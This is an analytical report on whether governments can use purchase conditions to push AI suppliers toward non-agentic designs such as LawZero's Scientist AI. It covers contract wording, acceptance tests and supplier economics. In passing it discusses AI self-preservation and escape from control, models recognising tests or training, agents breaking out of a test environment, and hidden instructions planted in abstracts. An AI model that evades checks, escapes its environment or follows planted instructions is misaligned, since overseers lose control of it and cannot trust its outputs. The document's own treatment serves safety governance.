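# Government procurement requirements as a lever for non-agentic AI design

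## Non-agentic AI and public purchasing

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services and building works by governments and the bodies they fund. These purchases now include artificial intelligence, from writing assistants to systems that process permits. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, are putting much of their effort into agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on their surroundings with little human direction. Some people want governments to use their contracts to obtain non-agentic AI instead, which answers, predicts or explains but has no goals of its own and does not act on the world. Governments would do this by setting purchase conditions, which a supplier must meet to win or keep a public contract.

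The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that advises governments on procurement, reports that public buyers who struggle with AI purchases increasingly ask how government spending could influence markets and reflect public values (*Is your government ready to buy AI?*, 2026).

### One drug review, done two ways

The usual way for a health agency to find out whether a drug works is a systematic review. Researchers search medical databases for every relevant trial, discard what does not belong, read the rest in full and copy out the numbers. If the trials are similar enough, they pool the results into one estimate, a step called meta-analysis. The FDA, the American drug regulator, considers such findings in decisions on drug safety, according to *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026). *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) cites figures of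 about 1,100 person-hours and 67 weeks for a traditional review.

A system that only answers can do part of this work. Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, tested one on studies of carvedilol, a heart drug also given to patients with cirrhosis of the liver. The researchers searched the databases themselves and found 703 different records. They then gave a language model the inclusion criteria and each record's title and abstract, and the model classified each record as in or out. It picked out 93 per cent of the studies that human reviewers had kept and rejected 96 per cent of those they had excluded. The 93 per cent figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 66 to 100, because so few of the 703 records belonged in the review. The model took about three hours, compared with an estimated 62 for people. People still had to check its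 inclusions and doubtful cases, and decide which papers qualified on a full reading.

Lin and Yeh's system is an agent that does the whole job in ten stages, from the search to a finished manuscript. Software built around Claude, a language model from Anthropic, drafts the search, queries two databases, screens the results, fetches the papers, extracts the data, runs the statistics and writes the article. It stops at five points for a human decision, such as which patients and treatments count. Lin and Yeh report no test results.

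*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures for a team of agents that starts from a single typed question. Its detailed test concerned the persuasive power of AI-written messages, not a drug, but the steps are the same. The agents retrieved 28 records, kept eight studies and found five of the seven in a published human meta-analysis. Their pooled effect was 0.143 on a standard scale, compared with the human team's 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement. That seems generous, because the human figure is practically nil while the agents' confidence interval excludes zero, and a reader could easily draw different conclusions from the two reports. Another agent, otto-SR, has better numbers. By Lin and Yeh's account, it reproduced 12 reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical evidence reviews, and caught 96.7 per cent of the relevant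 studies in screening.

The screening stage inside Lin and Yeh's agent is nearly identical to the carvedilol experiment. The model receives the criteria and one abstract, and returns "include", "exclude" or "uncertain" with a short reason and a confidence rating. In both products the model answers one question at a time. They differ in their scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A buyer who examined only the model would have trouble telling the products apart.

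### What makes a system an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency into three properties. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A patient with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but has none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program prefers winning to losing, while an ordinary classifier, trained only to fit its observations, has no such preference. All three properties come in degrees. The paper claims that dangerous agency requires all three, and that removing any one would therefore deal with most of the risk of losing control.

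On this account the carvedilol screener has very few affordances, but the model inside it may still be goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues hold that chat models typically acquire goals from their usual training, which rewards the answers people like. The screener does nothing but answer because its operators set it up that way, and a programmer could change that. Bengio and colleagues propose a stronger approach called Scientist AI, which would form hypotheses about the world and give probabilities for answers, and which they intend to be non-agentic by construction. A government can buy an answer-only arrangement today, but nobody sells a finished Scientist AI.

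Bounded AI is a middle course, limited by design to a stated task and a stated set of tools and permissions. A bounded system can be an agent, such as the software that drives a car. Bengio and colleagues think such narrow agents might be safe to run if their abilities stay limited enough.

The line between agentic and non-agentic AI is still disputed. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes a graded scale of autonomy, starting with systems that can do a single automated task, but acknowledges that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of legal definitions, bases the distinction on software structure, separating systems that run a single inference from those that run a repeated loop with tools. The structural definition is easier to use in a contract because an inspector can look for a loop and a list of tools, but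 it doesn't help with goals that the model acquired in training.

### Why some researchers want non-agentic AI and companies sell agents

The case for non-agentic AI starts from the difficulty of stating a goal exactly. A capable system will find the gap between the goal people wrote down and the one they meant. Staying switched on and gaining control of its surroundings also help a system reach almost any goal, so self-preservation can emerge even if no one asked for it. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system, once it exceeds human ability, could escape human control for good. They do not claim to know how likely this is, but they call for precaution because the harm would be extreme. They think a system without goals could still speed up science, check the actions that agents propose and help with research on safer AI. They also acknowledge that a user can turn a question-answering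 system back into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the replies.

Companies have commercial reasons to build agents instead. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites business sense and user demand, and Bengio and colleagues add competition between firms and between countries. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists 30 products that are both highly agentic and widely used. An older essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes the economic argument most fully. It disputes a suggestion by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would also do the driving.

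The essay replies that people want the finished result. It also applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. If a human check takes half the time, no improvement in the software can make the process more than twice as fast. In the drug review, Zou and colleagues' screener saved about 59 of the 1,100 hours that a traditional review takes, or roughly 5 per cent. To reduce the other 95 per cent, a developer has to automate the searching, reading, extracting and writing as well, and the obvious way to join those steps is an agent.

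The essay also argues that a system that can choose which data to look at, or how long to work on a problem, will often give better answers than one that cannot. If that is right, a buyer that bans agency loses accuracy as well as speed. The essay acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents. A purchase condition would also slow it, but the pressure to adopt agents comes partly from the buyer's own wish to save labour.

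### How a public purchase runs

Official guides divide the procurement process differently. The Australian Department of Finance's *Procurement lifecycle* has 13 steps, while the British Government Commercial Function's *Navigating the Procurement Pathway* has four phases: plan, define, procure and manage. Both describe much the same process, and the health agency with its drug reviews can serve as the example buyer.

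The agency begins with a need, a budget and some market research. How it describes the need at this stage does much to determine whether it buys an agent. A system that only answers is enough if the agency asks for faster screening, but a request for finished reviews effectively specifies an agent. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* treats agentic systems separately from "non-agentic forms of AI". It requires agencies that use it to define their business need and determine which agentic behaviour the work requires.

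The agency next writes the specification, the part of the tender that describes what the product must be or do. It then publishes the tender, companies bid, and officials evaluate the bids. In Australia an open tender normally stays open for at least 25 days, and officials must score every bid according to the plan they advertised. If the agency did not require non-agentic design, officials cannot fairly mark a bidder down for offering an agent.

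The contract then turns the winning bid into obligations, partly through standard clauses that governments use in many contracts. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*, Australia's model clauses for AI require the seller to meet the buyer's intended use and comply with the buyer's specification. Such a clause makes the specification binding, but it doesn't limit an AI system's agency unless the specification does.

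Before paying, the agency can require the product to pass an acceptance test. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) advises buyers to tie payment to tested functionality, set performance targets with penalties, and keep independent reviewers on the project afterwards. Monitoring matters more for AI than for products such as office furniture, because the supplier can change the model or add tools after the test. At renewal, the agency can extend the contract, invite new bids or leave. It can credibly threaten to leave only if it can switch suppliers, so the Partnership also recommends full access to data and help with the transition.

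Public agencies get much of their AI without writing a specification for it. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Ways to buy AI* reports that the public sector most commonly buys ready-made products, increasingly through central purchasing, and that some AI is added to services already under contract or comes as a free pilot. When an update adds an agent to an agency's office software, for example, the agency has written no specification for that agent.

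A supplier can avoid a purchase condition by not bidding, whereas a law binds every company within its scope. A grant pays for work that may never yield a product, and the rules can differ too. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* warn that procurement legislation may not cover some research contracts. A voluntary pledge is a company's own promise, and no payment depends on it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) classes procurement with insurance, auditing and investors' checks as ways to govern AI through financial incentives. It also acknowledges that demanding standards can keep smaller suppliers out.

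### The five links of the claim

The claim is that if governments make non-agentic design a condition of purchase, companies will build such systems and the design will become common. This depends on five things being true, and a different kind of evidence is relevant to each.

1. Someone can write the condition down and test it. The evidence is technical work on specifying and inspecting AI systems, together with the wording of the contract rules already in force.
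2. Enough public money stands behind the condition. Economic theory deals with when a customer can move a supplier, and company accounts show the public share, the part of a supplier's revenue that comes from public bodies. Moreira Tomei and colleagues draw their examples from the American military, with its $916 billion budget, and from Walmart and Apple. Those buyers are enormous in their markets, so their success does not settle what a government can do in the market for frontier AI.
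3. Suppliers comply. They could also refuse, or make a separate version for public buyers alone and leave their main product as it was. Historical cases bear on this, and so does the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models.
4. The design spreads from public purchases to private ones, an effect known as spillover. History has examples, and statistical studies of public purchasing and innovation can show how typical they are.
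5. Public bodies want such a product at all. Here the evidence is the record of what they buy and what research they fund.

Early hints about public demand are mixed. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI* concludes that the public sector mostly buys off-the-shelf licences for productivity tools. The Partnership interviewed more than 50 procurement experts for the guide, StateScoop reported. Many productivity tools only draft text or answer questions, so a ban on agency would affect their users little. But buyers of standard licences have little influence over the design, and the Digital Transformation Agency expects governments to move from experimenting with agents to actively using them.

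A procurement requirement for non-agentic AI works only if someone can test whether a system meets it. Otherwise, a supplier can relabel an agent as non-agentic and still get paid. If the requirement can be tested but doesn't influence the wider market, public bodies still get non-agentic tools for their own work, while other buyers continue to buy agents.

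## Writing and testing a purchase condition for non-agentic AI

A purchase condition for non-agentic AI needs wording that suppliers can follow and a test that officials can run. Scientist AI is the most detailed design for trying out such wording. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, proposed it with colleagues in 2025 and founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, that year to build it.

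### How Scientist AI would work

The 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues has two parts. The first is a world model, which generates theories that could explain its observations. Each theory is a set of statements about what causes what. Its weight depends on how well it explains the observations and on how short it is. The starting weight shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so a long theory has to fit the data much better than a short one to end up with a similar weight.

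The second part, the inference machine, receives a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is true. In principle it takes every theory T, works out how likely Y would be if T were right, and averages the results using the weights that follow from the data D:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose two theories fit the existing trials of a drug. One has a weight of 0.7 and implies an 80 per cent chance that the next trial will find a benefit. The other has a weight of 0.3 and implies a 10 per cent chance. The machine should answer 59 per cent, the weighted average of the two. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 80 per cent, which is more confidence than the evidence supports.

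Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average over all of them. It can train on examples simulated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code. Playing Go well takes a large network, but the network can learn from any number of games generated from those rules.

The design also separates a fact from someone's assertion of it. A chat model learns to continue text as people would. Scientist AI would record "the manufacturer wrote that the drug is safe" as an observation, and estimate the probability that the drug is safe. It would carry no memory from one question to the next. Its training would also define a single best answer to every question, so it could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A real network only approximates that best answer, though, and the safety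 questions arise from the difference between the two.

When Bengio and colleagues wrote their proposal, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in narrow domains. The proposal therefore includes a short-term plan to fine-tune an existing frontier model to estimate the risk in a user's request. This would be quicker, but with weaker safety assurances, because the model would still be shaped by its earlier training.

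### What LawZero has proved and built

In July 2026 LawZero released a formal safety case for the part that answers questions, now named the Predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) presented it as "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI". The theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is narrower than that description. It concerns how likely training is to accidentally produce a Predictor that helps to bring about a serious harm.

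They assume that the Predictor works behind a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of a harm that the designers have named, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if it raises the odds of the harm too far over the whole period of use, despite the guardrail. For the harms that the paper has in mind, such as an escape from human oversight, it would have to underestimate the danger many times in a coordinated way. The theorem is:

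$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

All possible Predictors can be sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Before training, some share of each group is dangerous, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such share. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. If, to use invented figures, one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice.

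The proof takes only a few lines because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The first is that dangerous Predictors are extremely rare. The paper illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. But errors often share a cause. A blind spot for one kind of manipulation could produce all 10,000. The theorem itself does not rely on independence. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors happen to match ways the Predictor can vary without much worsening its training score.

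The second assumption is that training does not favour the dangerous Predictors. The argument for it relies on consequence-invariance, which means that training can teach a Predictor to forecast consequences but never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. The safety case also needs starting assumptions and data that nobody has manipulated. Even a perfect Predictor must be safe enough with the guardrail in place, which designers have to check or assume for each use.

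The theorem's guarantee does not cover misuse, agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For a health agency, honest mistakes, such as an evidence-review assistant overlooking a trial, are probably the most important of these exclusions.

There is little to measure yet. The component that would turn raw text into labelled statements exists only as a list of requirements. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed design papers and one experimental paper, which tested existing open models. It listed no results from a trained Predictor. In July, LawZero (2026) described donated computing from the chip maker NVIDIA as essential to training and evaluating core components at scale. According to LawZero (2026), Canada and Germany have since committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Be Giant's *How to keep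 AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that they will first be used to guard other companies' AI systems. If those products follow the short-term plan, they may contain a model trained in the way that Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

### How a predictor becomes part of an agent

A predictor that returns only probabilities can still be used to build an agent. A programmer can write software that states a goal, lists some possible next steps and queries the predictor for the probability that each will lead to the goal. The software carries out the step with the highest probability, adds the result to its next query and repeats the process. The predictor has no goal of its own and its answers are honest, but the whole system is an agent because the software supplies the goal, chooses each step and stores the results in a file.

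LawZero expects people to build such combinations and wants the predictor to make them safer. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences. The paper also calls for independent verification and operational controls around the predictor. The same predictor could be part of a safe or unsafe system, depending on the software around it.

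A purchase condition that covers only the model would therefore let this agent through. If the condition covers only the surrounding software, a developer can put an assistant trained to please inside a program that allows one answer per question, and the product will pass even though it slants its answers.

### Four levels at which to require non-agency

A buyer can attach the condition to the training objective, the trained model, the surrounding system or the permissions the product has when in use. The wording and tests below are examples.

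| Level | Possible wording | Evidence from the supplier | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | "No stage of training rewarded or selected the model for the effects of its answers on people or events." | Training code, the data and rewards for each stage, and the rule for choosing the final version | Auditors read the code, rerun a small part of the training and compare the result with the supplier's logs |
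| Trained model | "The model's probabilities do not depend on who would like the answer." | Accuracy and calibration results, and access for the buyer's testers | Testers ask pairs of questions that differ only in who would like the answer |
| Surrounding system | "Each request leads to one model call. The product has no tools and keeps no memory between requests." | Source code of the scaffolding, a list of its connections, and sample logs | Inspectors trace the code, then plant a code word in one request and look for it in later answers |
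| Deployment permissions | "The product can read one folder and write to one table." | A list of accounts, access keys and network routes | The buyer's staff log in with the product's own account and attempt forbidden actions |

A condition on the training objective is the only one that addresses how a model acquires goals. In the safety case's mathematical version, training must treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of futures that are equally likely beforehand. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that drifts up or down at random while published forecasts nudge it. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot steer the number towards +10 from both sides, because any pull towards +10 must come with an equal pull towards −10. It could still steer the number towards zero, since that pull is symmetrical.

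Bengio and colleagues describe this requirement as "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", so the buyer needs to see the code. American computer-security ratings of the 1980s likewise required evidence about a product's design. Today's chat models would immediately fail the condition because their developers reward answers that people like. Many suppliers could not provide the evidence because they build on another company's model and have no records of its training. A supplier could also deliberately omit a training stage from its records, or breach the condition without meaning to by using customers' ratings to choose the next version.

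Testing the trained model requires less cooperation. A tester can give it the same trial results twice, adding the second time that the health minister has publicly backed the drug, and see whether the probability changes. It might, because training a model to please makes it "care" about the consequences of its outputs, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains. Testers need to choose the added fact carefully so that it has no bearing on the truth. Who paid for a trial, for example, would be a poor choice because it is evidence about how far to trust the results.

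This test fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. LawZero's own experiment makes this risk harder to dismiss. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, and the models could identify which sentence the disturbance had affected, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could learn to recognise when it is being trained. Even if a model behaves the same way when tested, a search can refute a safety claim by finding a dangerous Predictor but cannot certify the claim if it finds none.

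The surrounding system is easier to inspect, and there is a theoretical reason to keep it simple. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that when a fixed language model is joined to a general computing device, no algorithm can predict in every case whether the resulting agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limiting memory and running time makes the question computable, but still intractable. These results do not apply to a product that cannot run code or repeat its own steps. It therefore makes more sense for a buyer to forbid tools than to ask for a certificate that the product will use them safely. The condition fails if a later update adds a tool, or if an employee writes a script that feeds the answers back in as new questions.

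Permissions are the only level that the buyer can enforce without the supplier. They restrict what an agent can do without making it less agentic, so on their own they produce bounded AI. They also depend on ordinary computer security. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that the company had tested and validated. Franco and Gershenson add that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so a buyer should review permissions again whenever it connects another product.

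### A specification for an evidence-review assistant

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, propose a method for turning a principle such as human oversight into a requirement and then into procurement clauses. A clause can be a mandatory requirement, a criterion for scoring bids or a condition of acceptance. They have not yet tried the method on real tenders, but distinguishing these types of clause is useful here because suppliers can currently meet only some parts of a non-agency condition.

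Suppose the health agency wants help with the screening stage of its drug reviews. Its specification could read:

1. For each record, the product returns the probability that the study meets the agency's inclusion criteria, and quotes the words in the abstract that support its answer.
2. A member of staff starts each batch. The product makes one model call per record and cannot start another task.
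3. The product has no web access, cannot run code and carries nothing over from one record to the next.
4. The product's account can read the batch and write to one results table.
5. The product logs every input, output and model version. Staff can override any result, and the log keeps both the result and the override.
6. The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions or the surrounding software. The agency repeats the acceptance test before it accepts the change.
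7. The product finds at least 95 per cent of the relevant studies in the agency's test set.
8. Bidders disclose what each stage of training rewarded. The agency gives more points to products whose training did not reward the effects of answers.

The last item is a scoring criterion because a mandatory ban would probably leave the agency with no bids. The first item specifies a probability instead of a simpler "include" or "exclude" result so that agency staff can set the cut-off themselves. A missed study usually does more harm to a review than an unnecessary one, so a good screener leans towards inclusion. Under the strict definition in Bengio and colleagues, a classifier that puts extra weight on one class has a preference, and so a trace of goal-directedness. When staff set the cut-off, that preference becomes an open decision they have made.

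### What 3,000 clean trials show

The agency now runs 3,000 records through the product and counts breaches, such as a second model call, an attempt to open a network connection or a trace of an earlier record. If it finds none, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true breach rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This is because the chance of finding no breaches at a true rate of p is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.000998. A single breach would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent, and the agency would need roughly 4,740 trials in total, with no second breach, to bring it back down to 0.1 per cent.

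The carvedilol review had 703 records. At a breach rate of 0.1 per cent, a review of that size would have about an even chance of at least one breach. To show that this chance is below 1 per cent, the agency would need about 210,000 trials without a breach.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that later records resemble the tested ones. Thirty abstracts run 100 times each do not amount to 3,000 independent trials. Old records are unlikely to include an abstract in which someone has hidden instructions for the software. Testers can write some of these, but an attacker will look for one that works, and the failure rate in a random sample does not limit the attacker's chance of success. Inspection is better evidence here. If the product runs on a machine with no outside connection, the agency can rule out web access by checking the machine instead of running 210,000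 trials.

The agency needs to test accuracy separately, because a product that does nothing is also non-agentic. Bengio and colleagues note that a Predictor which always gives the same answer satisfies consequence-invariance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the screener finds at least 95 per cent of relevant studies, the agency needs to test it on 59 relevant studies and find that it misses none. Very few of the carvedilol records were relevant, so the agency would have to pool several past reviews. Unpublished reviews would be best, since the model's training data may include published ones.

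### What a buyer gives up

No trained Scientist AI exists, so it can't be tested against an agent. The closest comparison is between agents and current models restricted to giving answers, and the disadvantage of non-agency varies a lot by task.

Requiring non-agentic AI has no clear drawback for screening. The agent otto-SR found a slightly larger share of the relevant studies than the carvedilol screener did, but the two were used on different reviews and the gap is well within the margin of error. For a complete review, the main drawback is extra work for staff, who have to carry the results from one step to the next.

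Agents look harder to replace on the kind of research tasks that national laboratories do. *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026), published in December by the AI company BenchFlow, compares models on the physics benchmark FrontierPhysics. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 33.3, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 27.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 26.8. BenchFlow's own small model, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on research tasks that physicists wrote, scored 7.1. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for what its actions achieve, so a strict condition on the training objective would exclude this model. The comparison includes no pure predictor, so it is unknown how much performance a buyer would lose by using one instead.

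Public funders are interested in AI that experiments. ARIA (2026), the British government's agency for high-risk research, has considered a test in which models try to discover hidden rules by designing experiments with fictitious instruments. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor can also help design experiments, because its probabilities show which result would be most informative. A person or another machine would still have to run the experiments.

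Requiring a scientist to approve and start each experiment causes proportionally less delay when the experiments themselves take longer. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where software can often check a candidate solution immediately, with biomedicine, where every test is slow and expensive. If a laboratory test takes three weeks and a scientist needs a day to approve and start it, the human step adds about 5 per cent to the time. Adding a one-minute human step to a one-second check makes the work take about 60 times as long. A health agency that buys non-agentic AI would therefore face a smaller proportional delay than a mathematics institute would. However, Zitnik expects biomedical AI to reason over days to months and use computational tools along the way, and scientists using an answer-only product would have to manage that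 work themselves.

A blanket ban on buying agents would also leave a public body with little use for LawZero's first products, which are meant to guard agents.

### Setting limits on a matter of degree

One objection is that agency comes in degrees, so "non-agentic" has no sharp boundary. A company that lost a contract because its product was "too agentic" could reasonably complain that the buyer had never said how much agency was allowed.

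The contract can limit things that an inspector can count, without using the word "non-agentic". These include model calls per request, tools, minutes of operation without a human decision, data kept between tasks and money the product can spend. For example, a health agency might allow three calls per record, one to screen it, one to check the quotation and one to retry after an error, but forbid the product from setting its own next task. People can then agree on whether the product made a fourth call, even though they may disagree about whether it is non-agentic.

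Counting works less well as a test of human control. Abbasi and colleagues warn that oversight can exist on paper but be unusable in practice because of a poor interface or a lack of time. A reviewer who approves 703 records in an hour spends about five seconds on each. The agency could instead plant known errors among the results and require staff to catch a minimum share of them.

Limits of this kind also do not change any goals the model acquired in training. A frontier developer could meet the first six items of the agency's specification with a model it already sells, by switching off its tools and restricting the number of calls. The agency would get a safer assistant, but the developer could go on training agents as before. A mandatory clause on training would require a different kind of model, but a buyer can't check compliance without the developer's code and records. A developer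 has little reason to share those with one small customer.

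## How much of a supplier's revenue a buyer needs to change its product

The health agency in the earlier examples could ask a frontier developer to retrain its model without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The developer would compare what the agency pays with the cost of the change, including the revenue from any private customers it might lose. The result would depend mostly on how much of the developer's revenue comes from government.

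### How a public order can change a market

Companies invest in a product when they expect someone to buy it, an effect economists call demand-pull. A developer that sees no customers for non-agentic AI has little reason to build it. A government can become a customer by signing a contract or by making an advance market commitment, which is a binding promise to buy a product before its development starts.

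Early orders also help a supplier reach economies of scale. Software costs a lot to develop and little to copy, so the price depends on how many buyers share the development cost. If a screening tool costs $10 million to develop, covering that takes $1 million from each of ten buyers, or $50,000 from each of 200. A government can pay the high early price that private buyers refuse, as American military and space agencies did for computer chips in the 1960s.

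A public purchase can also reduce other buyers' uncertainty. Moreira Tomei and colleagues write the value of a risky AI investment as

$$RAV = E(X) - \lambda\,\sigma(X)$$

where E(X) is the average expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return, and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes risk. Suppose a hospital expects a screener to save it $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $800,000, and has a λ of 1. The screener is then worth $200,000 to the hospital. If a health agency publishes its acceptance test and the standard deviation falls to $300,000, the value rises to $700,000, although the product is the same.

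This effect is weaker when buyers are not worried. Moreira Tomei and colleagues think λ is low when there is hype about AI. With a λ of 0.1, the same test results would raise the screener's value from $920,000 to only $970,000. The effect also applies to any product that a government tests and publishes results on, including agents.

Finally, a public specification can become a standard, because other buyers copy the text and suppliers prefer building to one set of requirements rather than many.

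Moreira Tomei and colleagues use this last effect to argue that procurement can govern AI. American defence rules apply to a product from its first design to its delivery, and foreign companies must follow them to sell to the Pentagon. The paper suggests the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, which has three increasingly strict levels, as a model for AI. Its historical example is the Apollo programme, whose demands on contractors led to advances in microelectronics, software and materials that civilian industries later adopted.

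The paper's case for procurement is weaker than it looks. It attributes NASA's success partly to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which took effect in 1984, more than 11 years after the last Moon landing. It also compares procurement with the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the maker of a medical device shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. But the FDA regulates these devices rather than buying them, so a manufacturer that ignores it loses the whole American market, whereas a company that ignores a purchase condition loses only its public customers. The paper does not calculate whether that loss would be large enough to make a company change its product.

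### Two thresholds

Suppose a supplier has annual revenue R, and a share s of it comes from government. The supplier's margin m is the fraction of each extra dollar of revenue left after the cost of serving the customer. A government then makes non-agentic design a condition of purchase, which costs the supplier a fixed amount F each year to meet. If the supplier redesigns its main product, it also loses a proportion d of its private revenue, because some customers wanted the agent.

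The supplier can refuse, make a separate version for public buyers, or redesign its main product. Before its other costs, which are the same in each case, it earns:

| Choice | Annual earnings |
|---|---|
| Refuse the condition | m(1 − s)R |
| Make a separate version | mR − F |
| Redesign the main product | msR + m(1 − d)(1 − s)R − F |

A separate version is better than refusing if the margin on public sales exceeds the fixed cost:

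$$msR > F$$

A redesign is better than refusing only if that margin also covers the lost private sales:

$$msR > F + md(1-s)R$$

Suppose that revenue is $40 billion, the public share is 3 per cent, the margin is 50 per cent and the fixed cost is $400 million. Public sales of $1.2 billion then earn a margin of $600 million, so a separate version makes $200 million after the fixed cost. A redesign makes the same $200 million, less any margin lost on private sales. Private sales earn a margin of $19.4 billion, so the redesign pays only if they fall by less than about 1 per cent.

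The share that a buyer needs rises quickly as the redesign becomes less popular with private customers. For the same invented company:

| Private sales lost | Public share needed if the redesign costs $400 million | Public share needed if the redesign is free |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 21.6% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 34.7% | 33.3% |

The last column follows from the rule that a free redesign pays if the public revenue it keeps is larger than the private revenue it loses, or d < s/(1 − s). This limit does not depend on the supplier's margin or size. It also explains why armies can dictate the design of weapons. A company that makes more than half its sales to the military would do better to lose every private customer than to lose the military.

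Even a supplier that passes the second threshold may not redesign its main product. If both options have the same fixed cost, a separate version for the government is always more profitable, because the supplier keeps all its private customers. Redesign is more profitable only when running two products costs more than the margin lost on private sales. In the example, a redesign that loses 0.5 per cent of private sales forfeits $97 million of margin, so the company would choose it only if a second product added more than that to its costs. A government could rule out a separate version by insisting on the same product that the supplier sells to everyone else. The supplier would then have to redesign that product or refuse the contract.

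The thresholds assume that a supplier that refuses loses the public revenue. But a buyer that depends on the product may make an exception, and switching takes time. In June 2026, some months into its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, according to Fortune (2026). If public buyers in the example could credibly threaten to withdraw only two-thirds of their spending, the margin at risk would drop to $400 million, and a separate version would just break even.

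The other assumptions matter less, or could help the buyer. The example treats the $400 million as a yearly cost. If it is a single payment at the start of a four-year contract, it comes to $100 million a year, and the redesign can lose up to 2.6 per cent of private sales. If enough private customers prefer the non-agentic product, d is negative and the supplier gains private sales from the redesign. Reduced uncertainty and a common standard would make the product more attractive to these customers.

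### What the developers earn

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, 80 per cent of it from sales charged by usage. A week later the company added its third-quarter results. Revenue had reached $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

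OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, nearly 50 per cent more than in the quarter before. The figure comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which cites a person familiar with the matter. The article also notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. At these rates, Anthropic would take in $68 billion over a year, and OpenAI would take in $40 billion, the same as the invented company.

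OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, and the public sector's share of its revenue is not known. Anthropic executives gave a figure for their company in early 2026, in evidence for a lawsuit against the Pentagon. They expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Annual recurring revenue is what current contracts would bring in over a full year.

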